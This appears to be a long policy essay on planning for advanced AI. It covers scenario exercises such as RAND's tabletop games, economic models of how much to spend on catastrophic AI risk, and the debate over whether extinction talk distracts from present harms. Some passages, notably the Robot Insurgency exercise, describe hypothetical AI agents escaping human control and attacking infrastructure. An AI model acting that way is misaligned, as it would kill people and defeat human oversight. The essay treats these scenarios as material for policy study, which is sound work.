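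The repair also raises the question of when the crash programme has to begin. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends an international agreement to delay superintelligence, the two countries make their deal in 2029. Yet the project's forecasters now think AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a deal in 2029 comes too late, and verification would have to be ready within months. The project explains that a concrete story needs concrete dates, and it wants governments to act soon because nobody knows how much time remains. The plan could still work on an earlier schedule, but only if engineers can develop the checks in time.

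A policy that passes the test has one plausible route to success, but it may still be a bad policy. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking builders for a blueprint before awarding a contract. Builders should have to produce a blueprint to be considered, but having one isn't enough to win the contract.

The test can be unfair to modest measures. A law that makes developers pay for the harm their AI causes would do little in a story where a company must either keep using an AI system that may be misaligned or shut it down and lose its lead to a rival two months behind. But the law's supporters may be worried mainly about criminals who misuse AI, in a world where courts still work. The project accepts this defence and suggests that supporters write a story in which the law matters, then ask how likely that story is.

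One reader objected online that the check on incentives assumes rational governments, while real leaders also act out of pride or whim. Writers can allow for that if they state the reason, but they should not have a leader act irrationally only when the plan depends on it.

### *AI 2027* as a planning scenario

*AI 2027* is the best-known story of this kind, although Kokotajlo and colleagues intended it as a forecast. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese competitor follows closely. *AI 2027* predicts that such a race would lead to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

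Others have since used the story as a setting for testing policies. The liability law example comes from the AI Futures Project's attempt to do this, in which OpenBrain is the company that must choose. CFG, a European think tank, consulted the project informally while building its own scenarios.

Some critics argue that Scott Alexander's fame as a contributor led readers to give too much weight to a single, very American future. This is mainly a criticism of how people used the scenario, but it matters for planning because a policy designed for two close rivals might fail if ten companies reached the same level together, or if one led by several years. The AI Futures Project calls excessive attachment to one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of its method, and recommends writing several with different starting points.

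### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run the largest known series of tabletop exercises on advanced AI. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios in roughly the first year. Players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one of the scenarios and describes how a session works. Each session lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who don't need to prepare. They usually act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, in a world 12 to 18 months ahead but otherwise like the present. An expert briefs them on a crisis. They ask questions, discuss the options their staffs present and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis gets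 worse or takes an unexpected direction, and they have to decide again. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several sessions to identify the judgements that decisions depended on, the abilities players wished the government had, and the plans they wanted to find ready.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

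Players often wanted to help American companies by investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which officials could carry out only by bypassing the government's normal procedures.

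The players could not tell whether the company's claim or China's timetable was credible. They also had no quick way to judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and no established framework for working with AI companies. Their estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI, so the term's ambiguity affected advice on war and peace.

These gaps are the most useful result, because a government can hire people to test AI systems before it decides whether to race or negotiate. The exercise provides much less evidence about which response would work. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players never see what their decisions would have led to, and all six groups could recommend the same mistake without discovering it.

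### Different crises, similar gaps

Smith and colleagues describe four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. If China had done it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. But if an AI system had escaped human control, they would need China's help to lock down networks, which would be hard to get while acting against China.

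A week later in the story, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. The players wanted a reliable way to identify an attacker, a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect and a way to shut down particular machines. They also wished they had already set up a private channel to Beijing. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. Players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might also destroy equipment needed for the response.

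*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded and publicly supported. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed. In the second turn, another developer released an equally powerful model with few safeguards that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

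The Europeans spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, which they would have avoided by agreeing on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was, a problem that independent testers might have solved.

RAND has also run a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants. The players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural disease.

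Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a similar full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an American simulation that year in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Both American and European players in RAND's exercises wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems themselves. RAND helped design the exercises on both sides of the Atlantic, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the exercises had been designed independently.

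### Why a scenario gives no probabilities

Intelligence Rising is a game in which players run countries and AI companies that compete to build radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models or technical secrets was among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about war.

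The games' outcomes don't show that a real race would often end in war. The designers built the game around a race, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The lessons also come from the recollections of three senior facilitators, though an independent specialist questioned them. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing a Republican and a Democratic president, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders may be a poor guide to what those leaders would do. If 20 out of 43 games ended in war, planners would know that war was plausible under the game's rules, but they could not conclude that a real race had a 47% chance of ending in war.

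Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But detail also makes a scenario easier to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project warns that this can mislead a scenario's own writers.

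A planner can guard against this by using a story to find weaknesses in a plan and using other sources to estimate how likely the story is. The lack of verification technology was a real gap in the plan for a pause, no matter how unlikely the rest of the story was.

### Who writes the story?

Whoever designs an exercise chooses the crisis, the options and usually the players. In Robot Insurgency, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former American officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same session. In another session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI, and wrote a second turn that confirmed that control had been lost. Gifts from philanthropists, including the AI safety funder Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for the work, although RAND states that donors do not influence its findings.

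AI companies have more obvious interests. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately rehearsing the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Much of this planning concerned educating members of Congress, and the executives wanted to shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI said it uses such scenarios to prepare and does not consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

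*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) argues that exercises of this kind can work as marketing. They present legislators with a frightening future, and journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. Lawson does not reject contingency planning. But a company that writes the scenario can choose a disaster whose remedy suits the company, so a legislature would do better to commission its own exercises and let critics of the companies help write them.

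RAND's "day after" method goes back to the early 1990s. In a RAND scenario published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States did go to war with Iran in 2026, but Lawson judged in October that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. One miss does not discredit the method, which isn't meant to predict events. The exercises may even have helped to prevent such attacks by prompting better defences, and that possibility makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was useful or a false alarm.

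### Do governments act on the lessons?

Pandemic planning gives some reason to doubt that exercises lead to adequate preparation. In October 2016, British officials held Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe one. Covid-19 arrived just over three years later. A public inquiry found in 2024 that the authorities had not learned enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks. It also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planners had concentrated on influenza.

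The US government did follow up on its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. In June 2024, more than 50 experts, including officials from Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, spent four hours on a simulated incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). SoS-VO's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* noted that the organisers wanted it to inform a playbook for responding together, and the government published one in January 2025. But a playbook is much easier to provide than backup power systems or trained staff, which are closer to what players in the later exercises lacked.

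Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a quick way to identify the attacker. If players with this ability make better decisions than earlier groups, the government will have some evidence that the ability is worth paying for, which a list of players' wishes cannot provide. Because there are few sessions and the players change each time, only a large difference would be convincing. European governments could test triggers in the same way, by agreeing on a threshold for a national crisis, running the exercise again, and seeing whether ministers still spend their time arguing about whether there is a crisis.

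## How large a present cost does catastrophic risk justify?

Players in these exercises asked for better testing, monitoring and defences but didn't have to fund them. A finance ministry would have to, and it already has a standard way to compare money with lives. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risk than governments have been used to. Whether it supports slowing AI down is less clear, because delay may also lead to deaths.

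### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That total is the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much more employers pay for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

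At $10 million per life, a programme that cut every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth:

- 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 per person
- $10,000 × 340 million people = $3.4 trillion

The programme would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth about 12% of annual US GDP. The United States should pay no more than that for the whole reduction in risk, and less if a cheaper programme would achieve the same reduction.

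This calculation becomes unreliable when the risk is large, because the estimates behind it come from risks of around one in 10,000. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Few people could pay that, and each dollar they gave up would hurt more than the last. Economists therefore use models that account for how much people have left to live on.

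### How much should a country spend?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a society that faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Each year it divides its income between consumption and reducing that risk. The remaining risk can be written as:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^z

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and *z* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The last quantity, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case δ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half. The best level of spending satisfies:

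u′(c) = (risk removed by one more dollar) × βV

The left side is the wellbeing people lose when they consume one dollar less. On the right, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future.

In Jones's baseline case, catastrophic risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The justified spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran ten million versions with randomly drawn assumptions. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these versions, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was low or spending would do little to reduce it.

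These results are hard to reconcile with a simple value-of-life calculation. Output per person is about $85,000, so ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost each American about $134,000. Reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equation includes ten years of risk reduction but appears to include only one year of lost consumption.

If all ten years count as a cost, the baseline case no longer justifies any spending. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, a benefit worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would produce only about 40 cents of benefit. The same correction would lower the average across the random versions.

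The case for large spending becomes strong again if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, spending a year's GDP would remove 1.25 percentage points of risk, worth $125,000 per person. The case also becomes strong again if spending reduces risk much more effectively than Jones assumes.

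### What present people have at stake

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They start from Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

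They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, a network to detect new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then work out the value as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
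2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value, $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme passes the test even with these cautious numbers. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction is more likely. With that reduction, the main $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits exceed $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

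Shulman and Thornley would spend most of the money on pandemic defence, and they expect AI safety and governance to need no more than about $10 billion over the decade. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, by contrast, the United States would spend over $4 trillion a year on AI risk alone. The two analyses also differ greatly on what money can achieve. Jones's baseline implies that $400 billion would lower an American's risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points, less than a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Part of this gap may be real, because Shulman and Thornley choose the most promising measures against three dangers, while Jones considers national-scale spending on one.

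### Discounting and future generations

At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar of benefit in ten years counts as 51 cents today. A dollar of benefit in a century counts as about a tenth of a cent at 7%, or five cents at 3%. An agency could formally include people born in the next century and still give them almost no weight.

Shulman and Thornley report two reasons for discounting: the government could have invested the money elsewhere, and people prefer benefits sooner. The first is a good reason to discount money. The second is harder to defend across generations, because a death in 2126 is just as bad for the person who dies as a death today.

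Many longtermists, who focus on making humanity's long-term future go well, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not rely on this argument. It could justify cutting pensions and medical care, or paying researchers to abandon their fields, for a tiny reduction in existential risk, and voters would not accept such policies for long.

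They argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much, because the best measures pass that test and further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, which would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. Early detection might then halve the second chance, but this would cut the total by only another quarter of a point.

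Longtermism can still justify some extra spending. A refuge where a small group could survive and rebuild would save few people now alive, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the analysis can also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. People who express this view in a survey may still object to a tax that pays for refuges.

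The claim that longtermism adds little is weaker for AI than for pandemics. If the only effective measure were a long delay in AI development, it might require large sacrifices from people alive today and mostly protect people not yet born. Longtermism would then recommend very different policies from an approach that considers only present people.

### When is growth worth a risk of extinction?

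In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which appeared in a journal the following year, Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that quickly makes people richer but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption grows at rate *g* and people face an annual extinction risk δ. They should continue as long as:

δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is now about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. v(c) rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

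How soon this happens depends on γ, a measure of how quickly additional consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, even infinite consumption would raise wellbeing only from 6 units to 7, so no amount of wealth could justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all in any of these cases, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% gain.

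Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show what drives the choice. The simple model assumes that living standards would stay constant without AI. Houlden's 2024 extension, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the growth that would occur without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was best in some cases.

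The benefit of longer lives does not level off in the same way as the benefit of greater wealth. If AI cures diseases, it saves lives, which are also what extinction would destroy. Jones finds that large risks can then be worth taking.

### Bostrom's argument against long delays

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent medicine might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The simplest version of the argument assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy when:

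(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, although people could wait until the technology was safer.

In Bostrom's fuller models, the risk falls as safety research advances. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper discounts future years by 3%, assumes that life becomes twice as good after superintelligence arrives, and values each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before.

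| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 4 days | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 31.7 years | 12.5 years | 4.2 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when the risk falls very quickly and, unless the risk is extreme, often pointless when it falls very slowly. The risk that remains after the recommended wait is still large. A society that started with a 50% risk, reduced it by a tenth each year and waited the recommended 8.4 years would launch superintelligence with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

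Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready for use. In his models, the recommended course is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if someone can pause at that stage. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and concludes that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

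The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier launch.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent. In the discussion of the paper, one reader objected that people want not only to live longer but also for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that the paper examines only the interests of existing people, and that this is only one part of a plausible moral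 view.

Counting future generations greatly lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a delay. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, a year's delay benefits existing people only if it lowers the risk from AI by about two percentage points, because roughly that share of them would die during the year. If humanity might last for a million years, a one-year delay takes away very little of its future. The main drawback is another year of exposure to other existential risks. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply a risk of about 0.03 percentage points a year. A delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.03 points, less than a fiftieth of the reduction needed when only existing people count.

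Even from this viewpoint, a society should not wait until AI is perfectly safe. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the dangers that build up while waiting, and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent.

### Paying for safety with computing power

Safety research also takes compute away from serving customers and training stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially gives 50% of its compute to improving its AI, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts.

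The monthly chance of losing control rises as the AI becomes more capable, and falls as safety knowledge *S* accumulates, because the model multiplies it by e^(−S). Adding these chances over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the total probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator allows the company to cut customers' services by up to 11.5% over the 18 months, equivalent to about two months of service. The company moves the compute that would have provided those services into safety research, most of it early on, so that the knowledge gained reduces risk from then on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases *H* falls by roughly half.

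Gan also asks whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it delays when the company can finish that research and use its chips for something else. If at least 63.5% of all compute could serve customers at that point, the company gives up less by taking compute from customers now. If the share is lower, some should come from capability research as well.

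Gan takes the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research to match a judgement in that example, which Gan interprets to mean that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The results follow from those judgements and are not estimates of the real danger. If safety research is less productive, customers would give up the same services for less protection. A regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because some work serves both purposes.

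### How much depends on invented numbers?

Nobody can measure how often superintelligence destroys humanity, so every probability of that outcome in these models is a judgement. How much this matters depends on the decision. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% can change the answer from using AI for forty years to not using it at all. A government should therefore not use that model to decide between going ahead and stopping.

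Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates need not be accurate, because the risks often only have to exceed a low threshold. Under the cautious assumptions, their $400 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.062 percentage points, or about one in 1,600. The case for the pandemic measures does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The reply is weaker for AI safety, which has no comparable record to draw on.

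A more philosophical objection is that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a project that lowered its probability by one in a billion would save a thousand expected lives, worth $10 billion. Nobody could tell such a project from one that did nothing, so an advocate could justify almost any expense. Counting only present people removes most of this problem. For 340 million Americans, the same reduction is worth $3.4 million. This is a practical reason for governments to begin by counting only present people, even if their citizens also care about the distant future.

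The most serious unknown is probably how much spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's model, the best choice is to spend nothing if money does little to reduce the risk, and research that also speeds up AI could increase it. But governments do not have to settle the final budget now. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. With spending that low, a few billion dollars could fund promising work, and the results could show which kinds deserve more. The case for spending several percent of GDP is much less certain, and a government should want evidence from the smaller programme first.

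### Catastrophe as a limit

In all these calculations, a large enough benefit can make up for a higher risk of extinction. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), a paper for RAND, rejects this way of choosing a national strategy. It uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone. For example, everyone has a reason to reduce suffering because suffering is bad. Agent-relative reasons depend on who someone is, such as a president's duty to protect the country's own citizens.

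A strategy for transformative AI that benefits one country may endanger people everywhere. Cibralic argues that the risk of irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may pursue national advantage only within that limit, rather than simply balancing it against the risk.

Suppose racing ahead carries a 10% risk of extinction and a slower strategy carries 1%. A government using cost-benefit analysis would weigh the gains from racing against nine more percentage points of risk, and could choose to race if its economic forecast were optimistic enough. If it instead refused to accept any extinction risk above 2%, it would reject racing whatever the forecast. The limit would also protect foreigners, who would share the danger but have no vote.

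The government would still need to estimate the risks and choose the limit. A limit of zero would rule out every strategy, including permanent delay, because nuclear war and pandemics would remain possible. Any higher limit could allow one strategy and forbid another that is barely riskier. A 2% limit, for example, would allow a 1.9% risk and forbid a 2.1% risk, although nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. The government could handle this uncertainty by requiring those who favour the more dangerous strategy to show that it stays within the limit.

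## Does preparing for superintelligence take attention from present harms?

Whatever a government spends on guarding against superintelligence can't go toward reducing the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and deepfake pornography. Many critics also argue that talk of extinction makes people neglect these harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers this line.

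The charge combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. The second is that governments will move money and staff from present problems to hypothetical ones. The third is that companies gain influence over the rules by warning about their own products, and use it to steer legislators away from harms for which the companies could be liable today. Evidence against one claim does not refute the others. For example, the public might go on worrying about deepfakes even if the government assigned every AI specialist to superintelligence.

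### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the claim about public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

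The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

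The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but not consistently less worried about anything else. In the first study they even raised concern about immediate harm. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for the chance of false positives among so many tests, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce the drop. Its p-value implies a plausible range from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as Study 2's.

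Immediate harms also worried people more to begin with. Participants thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from tests of campaign messages. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised public concern, while campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure. If anything, it is harder to get voters to care about superintelligence than about immediate harms.

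But a survey experiment cannot show what happens to budgets or legislation. A respondent can rate two dangers as equally serious, but a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

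### Money and staff

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that the more urgent harms should come first because research money is limited. This is reasonable if work on present harms and work on superintelligence draw on the same budget and the later danger can wait, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years deny that it can wait.

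The available figures do not suggest that concern about catastrophic risk dominates the field. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, estimates that papers on bias, fairness and similar concerns outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The group also believes that Microsoft alone employs more people on bias, privacy and fairness than all companies together employ on existential risk. The group has a stake in this argument, and its ratio covers research papers rather than government spending. The ratio also doesn't show whether research on bias would have grown faster if nobody had worried about extinction.

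Britain is a more direct case. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

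Critics of existential-risk talk could cite this as the displacement they had predicted, although the institute's stated subjects still included present harms such as cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and mentioned in the letter that AI models might become dangerous without human direction. The government kept the harms it regarded as security matters, whether present or future, and removed those it regarded as social. Kyle wrote that other programmes in the department would deal with bias but gave no budgets, so it is unclear from the letter whether total spending on bias fell.

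People who worked on social harms had reason to object. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now, an American research institute, criticised the partnership with a defence laboratory and warned that military use of AI carries security risks of its own. They objected that national security was crowding out other work, which can happen whether or not anyone believes in superintelligence.

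### Political influence

Critics say that talk of extinction advertises AI's power and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did raise investment, the paper argues, that would not show that legislators neglected present harms. But the paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from those harms.

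That important concession applies whatever the executives talk about, since a company can resist rules by promising cures for cancer as easily as by warning of extinction. Companies do have opportunities to influence governments. Britain signed a deal with Anthropic when it renamed the institute, Meyer (2025) reported, and AI executives have rehearsed how they would lobby Congress after a disaster. Neither fact shows that a warning about superintelligence caused a government to drop a law on bias or privacy.

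Legislative records suggest that present harms received far more attention than extreme risks, at least until mid-2025. American state legislators introduced about 700 bills mentioning AI in 2024. The AI Futures Project considers that total inflated by bills that mention AI only in passing, but adds that the great majority concerned matters such as bias, privacy and child pornography. By its count, no law aimed at catastrophic misalignment had passed. California and New York later passed laws on leading developers' safety policies, so extreme risks now get some legislative attention.

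To establish the claim about influence, critics would need cases in which a company warned of extinction, lobbied against a law on present harms, and persuaded legislators to put the distant danger first. Lobbying records and legislators' stated reasons would be better evidence than executives' alarming interviews.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more ambitious argument for concentrating on familiar harms. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. A new AI method has little economic effect until companies build products with it, customers adopt them and organisations change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

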